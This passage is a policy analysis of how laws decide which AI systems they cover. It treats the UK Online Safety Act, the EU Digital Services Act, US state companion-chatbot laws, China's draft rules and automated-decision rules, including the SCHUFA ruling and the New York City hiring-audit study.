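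The disagreement depends on who generated the reply. Ofcom would be right if the person who built the character applied the automated tool, because the reply would be that person's content and the person chatting would be another user who encounters it. Rei-Anderson would be right if the person chatting applied the tool by typing a prompt, because nobody else would have seen the reply. Both readings are plausible, since the builder wrote the character's instructions, the person chatting wrote the prompt, and the platform's model produced the wording.

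According to Ofcom's explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation*, published on 18 December 2025, a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A month earlier, MLex had reported an Ofcom official's view that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area and that the regulator would handle them case by case.

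Even when a chatbot fails one of these conditions, the Act does not cover everything it writes. Ofcom (2026) explained in an update on 3 February that the duties on illegal content and children's safety apply only to content that users share with each other or encounter in or via search results. So an assistant with group chat is a regulated service, but a user's private conversation with it is outside those duties unless the assistant searches the web.

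### One answer in several products

Suppose the imaginary assistant, without searching the web, encourages a fifteen-year-old to stop eating. The Act treats those words differently depending on where they appear.

| Where the answer appears | Do user-to-user duties apply to it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In a private chat with the assistant | No | No other user can encounter it |
| In a group thread with a friend | Yes, on Ofcom's reading | The friend can encounter it |
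| In a screenshot on a social network | Yes, for the social network | A user uploaded it |
| In an email to a friend | No | Emails are exempt |
| In a private chat with a character another user made | Yes, according to Ofcom; Rei-Anderson doubts it | It depends on who generated the reply |

*Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor, gives two real products as examples. Replika lets a user talk to an AI girlfriend but not to other users, which makes it similar to a single-player game. Girlfriend GPT lets users share the characters they create, so it seems to be a user-to-user service, even though a lonely teenager could have the same conversation on either product.

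Winston Taylor also doubts whether the output of a chatbot the provider controls is user-generated content, even on a service the Act clearly covers. If it isn't, the provider may have no duty to act on the answer in the group thread. Ofcom could reply that the person who prompted the assistant applied an automated tool, which is enough under section 55.

Illegal content poses another difficulty because many offences require intent. The Act recognises that a bot's output can amount to an offence, but Winston Taylor notes that it doesn't expressly settle whether a bot can have the necessary state of mind or whether its actions count as those of its user or provider. If intent can't be inferred, the content may not be illegal under the Act, in which case the provider has no duty to remove it. The rules on content harmful to children avoid this problem because they depend on the content's effect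 on children, regardless of who or what wrote it.

The gap for private conversations affects a common use of chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both turn to them for companionship. Many popular assistants search the web, so the Act covers some of what these children read. But someone who wants company has little reason to ask for a web search, so companionship is among the uses the Act is most likely to miss.

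In 2026, ministers gained a power to extend the Act to these conversations for illegal AI-generated content, but doing so would take more than deleting the words "another user". Taking down a post protects people who haven't seen it yet, but a chatbot's private reply has only one reader, who has already read it. Rei-Anderson adds that chatbots' responses are unpredictable, that they can do harm even when no single message is illegal or harmful, and that a duty to monitor conversations could compromise users' privacy. Duties suited to chatbots would probably concern how developers train and test the model.

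### The Grok investigation

The main test of the trigger so far is Ofcom's investigation of the social network X over Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which acquired X in March 2025. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) describes three ways people use Grok. X has a public account, @grok, that replies when users tag it in a post. X also has a private Grok chatbot, whose output users can post directly. xAI also offers Grok as a separate app and website.

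In early January 2026, the @grok account was posting sexualised images of real people at users' request, and some reports concerned images of children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Because X is a user-to-user service, Ofcom could examine whether the company had assessed the risk of such images, tried to stop UK users from encountering them, and removed them quickly. Ofcom also announced an audit of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices that its researchers managed (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

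Ofcom said in its February update that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. A user could get the same image there with the same request, but the illegal content duties did not apply unless other users could encounter the image on that service. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI under the Act's separate rules on pornography and age checks.

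Other laws did apply to the app. On 6 February 2026 it became an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI. The gap was therefore in the preventive duties that Ofcom enforces. A person who requests an image can be prosecuted, but the offence doesn't require xAI to assess the risk before releasing an image generator.

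Lawyers disagree about how the Act applies even to X. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* concludes that Grok is "clearly in scope" because it is part of a social network where other people can post or view its output. That must be right when a user takes an image from the private chatbot and posts it. It is less certain when the @grok account posts the image. If X controls the account, the account isn't a user, and its posts might be X's own content. Ofcom would then have to argue that whoever tagged the account applied an automated tool. That argument gets some support from Winston Taylor's analysis, which observes that section 55 depends on who applies a tool, not who controls it.

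City AM reports that X has treated the chatbot as a separate product. That position could work against X. A bot can count as a user if neither X nor anyone acting for X controls it, and its posts would then be user-generated content.

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the duties on children's safety without making findings on them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had found pornography behind X's age gates that unverified accounts could still see in certain circumstances. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision by 14 October, and the case was still open at the start of December, with a further update due before the end of the year. X could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10%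 of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

A decision against X would confirm that a social network must control the risks of a chatbot built into it, but would not change the legal position of the standalone app.

### Adding group chat by software update

If the developer of the chat-only assistant releases group chat, the assistant immediately becomes a user-to-user service, even if nobody has started a group, because the function alone is enough. The developer must then assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it, and give users a way to report it. If children are likely to use the assistant, the developer also has further duties to protect them.

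The trigger takes effect quickly after the update, but it is tied to the wrong change. The new duties still don't cover the private conversations, which are as dangerous as they were on Monday. The developer could also escape those duties by withdrawing group chat, without making the model any safer.

Smaller functions can have the same effect. A button that publishes the conversation at a link on the developer's own site probably brings the assistant within the definition, because other people then read the content by means of the service, and under Ofcom's guidance users needn't be registered. A button that only copies an answer for the user to paste into an email doesn't. Winston Taylor points out that the user doesn't have to intend to share anything, citing Meta, which made conversations with its Meta AI assistant public.

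### Agents that message other agents

Suppose Alice's agent asks Bob's agent whether Bob is free for dinner on Friday. If the message goes by email, and the service carries no other user content, the exemption applies. If it goes through a messaging channel inside an assistant that both people use, the message counts as content Alice generated, because she applied the tool that produced it. The assistant is a user-to-user service if Bob may encounter the message, perhaps in his agent's activity log.

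If Bob can't see the messages, whether they count as user-to-user communication depends on whether his agent is itself a user. An agent can be a user only if the provider doesn't control it, and here it is unclear who does. The provider runs the agent on its servers and can change or stop it at any time, but Bob decides what it should do. Section 55 doesn't specify which kind of control matters. The rule is easier to apply to a bot that one company builds and runs on another company's social network.

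Agents from different developers might also communicate directly, without a shared platform. It would then be hard to identify a single service that has both Alice and Bob as users.

These distinctions have little to do with risk. A fraudster's agent could use email, a shared channel or a direct connection to trick Bob's agent into making a payment. Bob would lose the same amount each time, but the user-to-user duties would probably apply only to the shared channel.

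### A social network populated by agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network with communities, threads and votes. According to Tsaaro's *Moltbook and the privacy questions behind an “AI only” social network*, only AI agents may post and comment there, while humans may register and observe.

Section 55 handles a network without human authors fairly well, even though the trigger depends on contact between users. People who set up agents to post on Moltbook are applying automated tools, so the posts count as theirs. An agent that Moltbook doesn't control can also be a user itself. Moltbook therefore appears to be a user-to-user service, and the Act would apply if it had links with the UK, such as a significant number of UK users. Agents probably don't add to that number, because Ofcom's guidance counts only individuals in the UK and entities formed there.

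Digital Watch's *Moltbook* found that most of the agents were executing scripts designed to imitate human conversation, which strengthens the argument about tools. ComplexDiscovery's *Moltbook and the Rise of AI Agent Networks* also notes that many legal systems can treat a company's agent as its tool or authorised representative. The argument would be weaker for an agent that chose for itself what to post, but such an agent could still qualify under the rule on bots.

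The Act would treat a similar network differently if the provider ran all the agents. Those agents would not be users, so their posts would probably be the provider's own content. If human visitors could only comment on and rate the posts, the service would then fit the exemption for comments on provider content. Its feed could still look identical to Moltbook's and contain the same encouragement to self-harm. A company could therefore change how the Act treats its service by replacing its customers' agents with its own.

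### The EU test of dissemination to the public

The EU Digital Services Act has a narrower test. It defines an online platform as a hosting service that also disseminates users' information to the public at their request. Disseminating to the public means making the information available to a potentially unlimited number of third parties. Email and private messaging fall outside the test because the sender chooses a limited set of recipients. A closed group does too, unless it admits people automatically, without a human deciding whom to let in.

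An assistant that lets six friends chat in a private thread is therefore a user-to-user service in the UK but not an online platform in the EU, although the EU's lighter duties for hosting services may apply. A public library of user-made characters would probably meet both tests, at least for the characters themselves. EU law also exempts public sharing that is only a minor feature of another service and can't be used separately, unless the company combined the two to avoid the rules. The UK definition has no such exception, so a small update can more easily change an assistant's legal position there.

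The EU test is somewhat simpler to apply to agents, because the user must be a person or an organisation. A post on Moltbook would belong to whoever set up the agent, so no one would need to decide whether the agent was a user. It could still be hard to show that the owner requested a post that the agent came up with on its own. Messages between Alice's and Bob's agents would normally remain private and fall outside the test.

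Posts by @grok fit the EU definition poorly. Yaşar observes that lawmakers designed the Digital Services Act mainly for intermediaries and other people's content, and that content a platform generates "does not sit comfortably" within it. But X is already a very large online platform, so it must also assess risks from its "related systems", the phrase at issue in the dispute over ChatGPT. Yaşar argues that Grok may well be one, since users can open it from a tab in X and post its images there directly. X might then have to add safeguards to the chatbot and its underlying model. Changes to the model could also make the separate Grok app safer.

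The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January 2026. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, the investigation also covers the use of Grok in the systems that recommend posts. The EU may therefore be better placed than Ofcom to deal with how Grok works, because its risk assessment duty is broad. However, that duty applies only to services the Commission has designated.

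The EU test is no better for private conversations, because a reply that only one person sees has not reached the public. A companion app that never searches the web and has no public library would be neither an online platform nor a search engine under EU law.

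## Human-like conversation as a trigger

Since 2025, US states have been writing laws for companion apps, which can fall outside the search and user-to-user triggers. The trigger in these laws is how human the conversation seems, whether it continues from one day to the next, and how personal it becomes. Twelve states had passed such a law by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York and California passed the first of these laws, with noticeably different definitions.

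### New York's three elements

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an "AI companion" is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user by:

1. retaining information on earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged;
2. asking unprompted, emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
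3. sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Because the elements are joined by "and", an app must meet all of them to count as an AI companion. Suppose an app remembers everything and discusses a user's divorce every night, but never asks about feelings unless the user raises them. It isn't an AI companion because it lacks the second element. The developer of a covered app could therefore take it outside the definition by instructing the model not to ask unprompted questions about feelings.

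The second element also differs from a search function or a group chat, which a developer adds deliberately. A new version of a model might start asking "how are you holding up?" without anyone deciding that it should, and the developer might then learn only from testing, or from users, that the law applies.

The duties are fairly light. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it.

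### California's test of social needs

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed in October 2025, defines a "companion chatbot" as an AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language, that gives human-like replies adapted to what they say, and that "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Here too, a system must have all three features, but almost every modern chatbot has the first two, so whether the definition covers a chatbot usually depends on whether it can meet social needs.

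The definition adds that a chatbot may meet those needs "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features", such as a human name or personality, and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It is unclear whether these are requirements. "Including" normally introduces examples, so a court could treat a chatbot with no persona as a companion chatbot. But the statute joins the two items with "and", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists human-like features as if they were a separate element.

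California's trigger is partly capability-based, because a chatbot need only be capable of meeting social needs, whatever its developer designed it to do. It doesn't have to ask unprompted questions. The trigger is also harder to check than a feature such as group chat, and the statute doesn't define "social needs", although it defines "video game" in some detail.

The uncertainty matters more in California because an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Operators must have a suicide and self-harm protocol, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. For users they know are minors, they must also send a reminder every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

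### What the exclusions spare

Both states exclude customer service bots and certain tools for work and research. Without the customer service exclusion, a bank's help bot that greeted customers warmly and remembered their last complaint might need a suicide protocol.

California has two further exclusions. The first covers a video game bot whose replies are limited to the game and that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other topics unrelated to the game. The second covers a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant, provided it does not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. A phone app with the same voice assistant doesn't qualify, because it isn't a stand-alone device. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version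 of the bill that excluded only customer service bots.

New York's and California's exclusions for work tools can produce opposite results for the same product. New York excludes a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. California excludes a bot "used only" for certain purposes, including productivity. Millions of people use general assistants for spreadsheets, and some of them also use them for companionship. The developer of a general assistant can plausibly say that it is primarily designed and marketed for work, but not that people use it only for work.

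New York's exclusion adds a purpose test to a feature test, and the two can give different results. An assistant sold to office workers might remember their worries, ask about them and discuss them for months. It has all the features but may be excluded because of its purpose. An app sold as a friend for lonely people is meant for companionship, but if it deletes every conversation at midnight, it lacks the memory that New York requires.

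### The laws of 2026

According to Tobey and colleagues, most of the twelve laws cover only bots that have human-like features and keep up a relationship from one interaction to the next. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader laws, which cover bots that simulate human conversation and interaction through text, audio or video. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the same group without Connecticut and adds that the service must be open to the public and *primarily* simulate human conversation. "Primarily" might exclude the imaginary assistant with a browser and payment tools, if its developer could show that people mainly use it to get tasks done.

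Nine of the twelve laws take effect in 2027. Connecticut's law differs in its duties as well as its scope. It forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of specified harmful interactions, so a developer has to examine the model's abilities before release.

In September 2026 California's governor signed further chatbot legislation, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Developers must also assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. One of the bills behind this effort, SB 1119, kept the definition from SB 243, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of the 25 June version, *SB 1119* (2026). That version would have required chatbots to delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default, unless a parent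 agreed to longer memory. This default complicates the trigger, since a chatbot without access to past conversations is less able to sustain a relationship. The definition probably still applies, because the system remains capable of remembering and a parent can turn the memory on.

New York changed its approach more radically. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law, effective 1 January 2027, that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a chatbot interacts with someone under 18, as Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), a late version of the bill with the same number of features and the same starting date, applies to any generative AI system that has a natural language interface and provides "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if the system doesn't simulate a relationship.

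The elements of the 2025 definition reappear in this bill as prohibited conduct. A chatbot may not ask minors unprompted emotional questions, flatter them, suggest that it is human, or use personal information that it acquired in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The bill is much harder to avoid than the 2025 law. A developer who removes the emotional questions escapes the 2025 law's duties and can keep the other features, but is still subject to the bill's other eleven prohibitions.

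The vague terms are now in the prohibitions rather than the trigger. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories were broadly worded or undefined, which made it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a pupil "good question" may be flattering or just polite. S. 9051-B sets civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so cautious developers might make their products for minors very dull.

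Congress has moved more slowly than the states. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. The bipartisan CHATBOT Act would strengthen parental oversight, according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions*. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions. The original bill defined these as chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and are designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Neither bill appears to have become law.

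### An assistant, a tutor and a game character

The differences are easier to see when the same products go through each test.

| Product | New York, 2025 law | California, SB 243 | New York, S. 9051-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | Probably outside | Probably covered | Covered |
| Homework tutor that asks how the pupil feels | Covered only if it also remembers and keeps up a personal dialogue | Uncertain | Covered, unless it qualifies for a narrow exclusion |
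| Game character connected to a general model | Covered only if it has all three elements | Uncertain, and may lose the game exclusion | Covered |

The general assistant remembers its users and will discuss their personal lives for as long as they like. In New York, its developer can deny that it was designed to simulate a relationship, and can also rely on the exclusion for products marketed for efficiency or research. In California, it can probably meet social needs, and the state's exclusion doesn't apply because people don't use it only for work.

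If the tutor asks a twelve-year-old, unprompted, whether she is feeling all right, it satisfies New York's second element, but a dialogue about fractions isn't personal. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) describes a hypothetical pupil who finishes a maths problem and then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. If the tutor discusses the friendship and returns to it the next day, it may meet all three elements. The remaining question would be whether anyone designed it to simulate a relationship. The exclusions don't clearly cover the tutor, since teaching a child is not obviously "efficiency", "research" or "technical assistance".

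S. 9051-B is stricter on the tutor. It would prohibit the unprompted question and any output implying a professional relationship or an authority figure's role. A tutor that calls itself the pupil's teacher might therefore break the law even if it only discusses fractions.

Suppose a game studio replaces an innkeeper's scripted lines with a general language model. If a player can get the innkeeper to talk about depression, California's game exclusion no longer applies. The innkeeper would still be a companion chatbot only if it could meet a user's social needs. It probably could if it remembered the player's troubles and offered comfort, but it might not if it forgot each player who left the inn. S. 9051-B has no exclusion for games and prohibits outputs that suggest the system is a fictional character who is human or alive. An innkeeper written by a language model would constantly produce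 such outputs, so the studio would have to keep it away from minors. The bill applies only to generative AI, so a fully scripted innkeeper could use identical words.

### How people use general assistants

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged eight to seventeen, along with their parents, in August and September 2026. *Children of the Digital Age* reports that 81% of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those, 53% used chatbots for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of child users used chatbots daily, and that 64% of adults used them.

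An earlier survey seems to show far more companionship. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that McStay and Vian Bakir screened 1,279 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18 in 2025 and found that 1,009 (79%) had used an AI companion. Of those users, 78% named ChatGPT as a tool they used. Their most common reason was getting advice, and the least common was romance and sex, at around 5%. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once.

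Ofcom's 9% counts children who gave company as a reason for using a chatbot. McStay and Bakir's 79% counts anyone who had used an AI companion, and some of those users evidently meant general assistants that they consulted for advice. The 79% is therefore weak evidence of how many teenagers have anything like a relationship with a chatbot. The 9% may miss some who do, because a child who asks a chatbot for advice about a friend might not call it company. Neither figure measures harm, although McStay reports that 7% of the teenage users were withdrawing into these relationships.

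Both surveys make it hard to justify separating companion products from assistants. McStay concludes that a policy about a special category of companion product will miss most of the use. A child's purpose can also change within one conversation, as it does for the pupil with the maths problem, so classifying the product in advance can't establish what the child is using it for.

A trigger that covers every chatbot suits some duties better than others. It is reasonable when the duty is to have a protocol for users who mention suicide, because the protocol has almost no effect on an assistant's other users. A ban on memory, however, would take a useful function away from the many children who use chatbots for help with homework. For duties like this, lawmakers need either a narrower trigger or good evidence that the function itself does harm.

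### Broad wording and relabelled products

Companies object that the definitions cover far more than companions. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned before SB 243 became law that its wording could cover harmless website chatbots and virtual assistants. IAPP's *A view from DC* makes a similar point about Washington State's law. A company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty wants it to be friendly and remember customers, so it may unintentionally create one that counts as a companion.

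The usual solution is to exclude products by function, but this rewards companies for relabelling. New York's 2025 exclusion is particularly weak because it depends partly on marketing, which the developer controls. Some proposed exclusions were even broader. *Six states, one playbook* (Transformer, March 2026) found that five of the six state bills it examined exempted chatbots housed within another service. That could have spared popular chatbots from Meta and Google, and Google supported three of the six bills. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) likewise reported that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. They did not always succeed. Hawaii's bill was among the six, but Tobey and colleagues describe its final law as the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow functions.

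S. 9051-B handles relabelling better. It exempts customer service bots and research tools only if they are "unable to respond" on topics outside their purpose, and a developer can't satisfy that condition by changing an advertisement. But the condition is hard to meet, because users often find ways to steer a general model off its subject. If a customer once persuaded an airline's bot to discuss a divorce, a court that read "unable" literally would have to find that the airline had lost its exemption. A requirement to take reasonable steps to keep the bot on topic would be easier to meet but more open to dispute.

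The UK government faces the same choice. In June 2026 it announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and said it would restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. McStay argues that a rule limited to sexual role-play would not cover an assistant that a teenager confides in, while a rule covering emotional support would be very hard to define and easy for a well-funded developer to dispute. He proposes regulating "emulated empathy", meaning technology built to look as though it cares, and recommends an IEEE standard on the subject, written by a group he chaired. General assistants and companion apps share this design property, but a regulator would still have to decide how warm a chatbot must sound before it appears to care.

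### China's test of emotional interaction

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, opened draft rules on human-like AI interaction to public comment in December 2025. The draft covers services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles, and that also interact emotionally with users. A service must do both to be covered, but it doesn't have to remember users. A single emotional conversation with an invented character could therefore qualify, although it wouldn't meet New York's 2025 test.

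The draft combines this trigger with one based on size. A service with at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide. Whether the draft would cover a general assistant depends on what counts as emotional interaction, much as coverage in California depends on what counts as a social need.

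### Enforcement so far

No court appears to have interpreted New York's or California's definition yet. State attorneys general have instead relied on older consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Kentucky was the first state to sue the companion chatbot company Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. They sued under their consumer protection laws, which don't require them to prove that ChatGPT is a companion.

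## Automated decisions and the human in the loop

Laws on automated decisions mostly protect people who, unlike chatbot users, never see the software, such as a job applicant whose CV a program scores. Whether these laws apply depends on how far a machine replaces a person in making the decision. A company can therefore take a system out of scope by adding a human in the loop, a person who reviews or approves the system's output before it takes effect. The laws differ in how much that person has to do.

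### Five wordings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person explicitly consents, a contract makes the decision necessary, or a law authorises it. In guidelines last revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities require a human reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. A company therefore can't avoid the prohibition by adding any human step, however brief, as a literal reading of "solely" would allow.

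The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar idea into statute. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also relaxed the prohibition on such decisions, so companies may now take most of them if they tell the person affected, let that person contest the result and provide human intervention on request.

California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* explains that technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the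 decision.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring and promotion. The city's enforcement department reads this to mean that the employer does one of three things with a simplified output, such as a score or ranking: relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. The law therefore still covers a tool whose score counts most, even if a person carefully reviews the result, but it doesn't cover a tool if the score and an interview each count for half.

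Colorado has the widest wording. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers systems used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. If both are true, the law applies regardless of how much human review there is.

| Law | Wording | Human involvement that takes a system outside |
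|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | A person with real power over the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | no "meaningful human involvement" | Much the same, but written into the statute |
| California | "substantially replace" | A reviewer who meets three stated conditions |
| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | A person who gives some other factor at least as much weight as the score |
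| Colorado | "materially influence" | None, if the output affects the outcome |

The last two laws depend less on what the reviewer does than on how much the machine's output matters to the decision, and that is harder to change by adding a step to the process.

Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. Colorado repealed that Act in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's duties on automated decisions also begin on 1 January 2027.

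### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

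The EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether Article 22 could apply to the score itself. Its reasoning in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was as follows:

1. Article 22 requires a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the word is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
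3. SCHUFA produced that probability automatically.
4. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant.
5. The score was therefore itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it.

The Court was also worried about circumvention. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it calculated the score. The lender would not be able to explain it either, because lenders generally don't know how the score works.

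Without the ruling, a lender could avoid the rules on automated decisions by buying a score, having an employee press "refuse", and telling the applicant that a human had decided. Under the ruling, SCHUFA has already made an automated decision before the employee clicks, so the click doesn't change how the law treats the score. The same reasoning could apply to a recruitment company that scores applicants for employers.

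The ruling's reach is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behaved. If a lender's staff approved one in four applicants with low scores, a court would have to decide whether the lender still drew strongly on the score. The circumvention argument also concerned three parties. An employer that builds its own scoring system can explain how it works, so the gap in legal protection is smaller. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

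### California's narrower rule

California first proposed a rule closer to the SCHUFA ruling. A March 2024 draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) covered technology that substantially *facilitated* human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The final rules changed "facilitate" to "replace", so a company can now rely heavily on a score if a qualified person actually reviews it.

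Privacy and labour groups objected that this would leave many workers unprotected. EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA* argued that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by deciding that its system did not replace human judgment, and that even "a modicum of human involvement" would be enough. Other commenters asked the agency to explicitly require that reviewers have enough time and resources.

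The agency rejected these criticisms in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments. It said that a business using covered technology breaks the law if it declares itself exempt, and that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. It also rejected the opposite request, that reviewers only need to be equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate" instead of having to review each one.

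EPIC's "modicum" seems exaggerated, because a person who only clicks a button does not meet the second of the three conditions. But the agency's requirement about time appears in a reply to a comment, not in the rule itself, so a court might not adopt it. In its answer about self-certification, the agency also assumes that someone will check. Several commenters warned that companies had already used minimal human involvement to get around Local Law 144, which is the best available test of what happens when almost nobody checks.

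### What 391 employers published

Employers that use a tool covered by Local Law 144 must commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for the published results and notices in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began.

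The researchers took a random sample of 391 employers from a list mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, along with large providers of internships. The 155 student investigators spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
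|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but not all of those employers necessarily broke the law. Some might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool fell outside the definition, or might be waiting for an auditor. Others might have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Notices are even harder to count, because employers may send them to applicants by email or post, and the students did not apply for jobs.

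Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are in breach. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers were covered. Assuming all 18 that published audits were covered, the share of covered employers that published one could be anywhere from under 5% (if all 391 were covered) to 100% (if only those 18 were).

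The definition causes much of this uncertainty. Two employers can use the same model and owe different duties because one gives the score more weight. Applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives the score, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's view of it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

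Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an unfavourable audit. The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while such an audit could help an applicant bring a much more expensive discrimination case. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat it as a warning sign if the ratio of a group's selection rate to that of the most-selected group is below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market would fail this test, and that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them. The favourable published results are what one would expect if employers were withholding bad ones, although the study can't prove that they were.

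The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on an IT company's blog, says the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17. It adds that the city had received only two complaints and that only three of the auditors' twelve test calls reached the right place.

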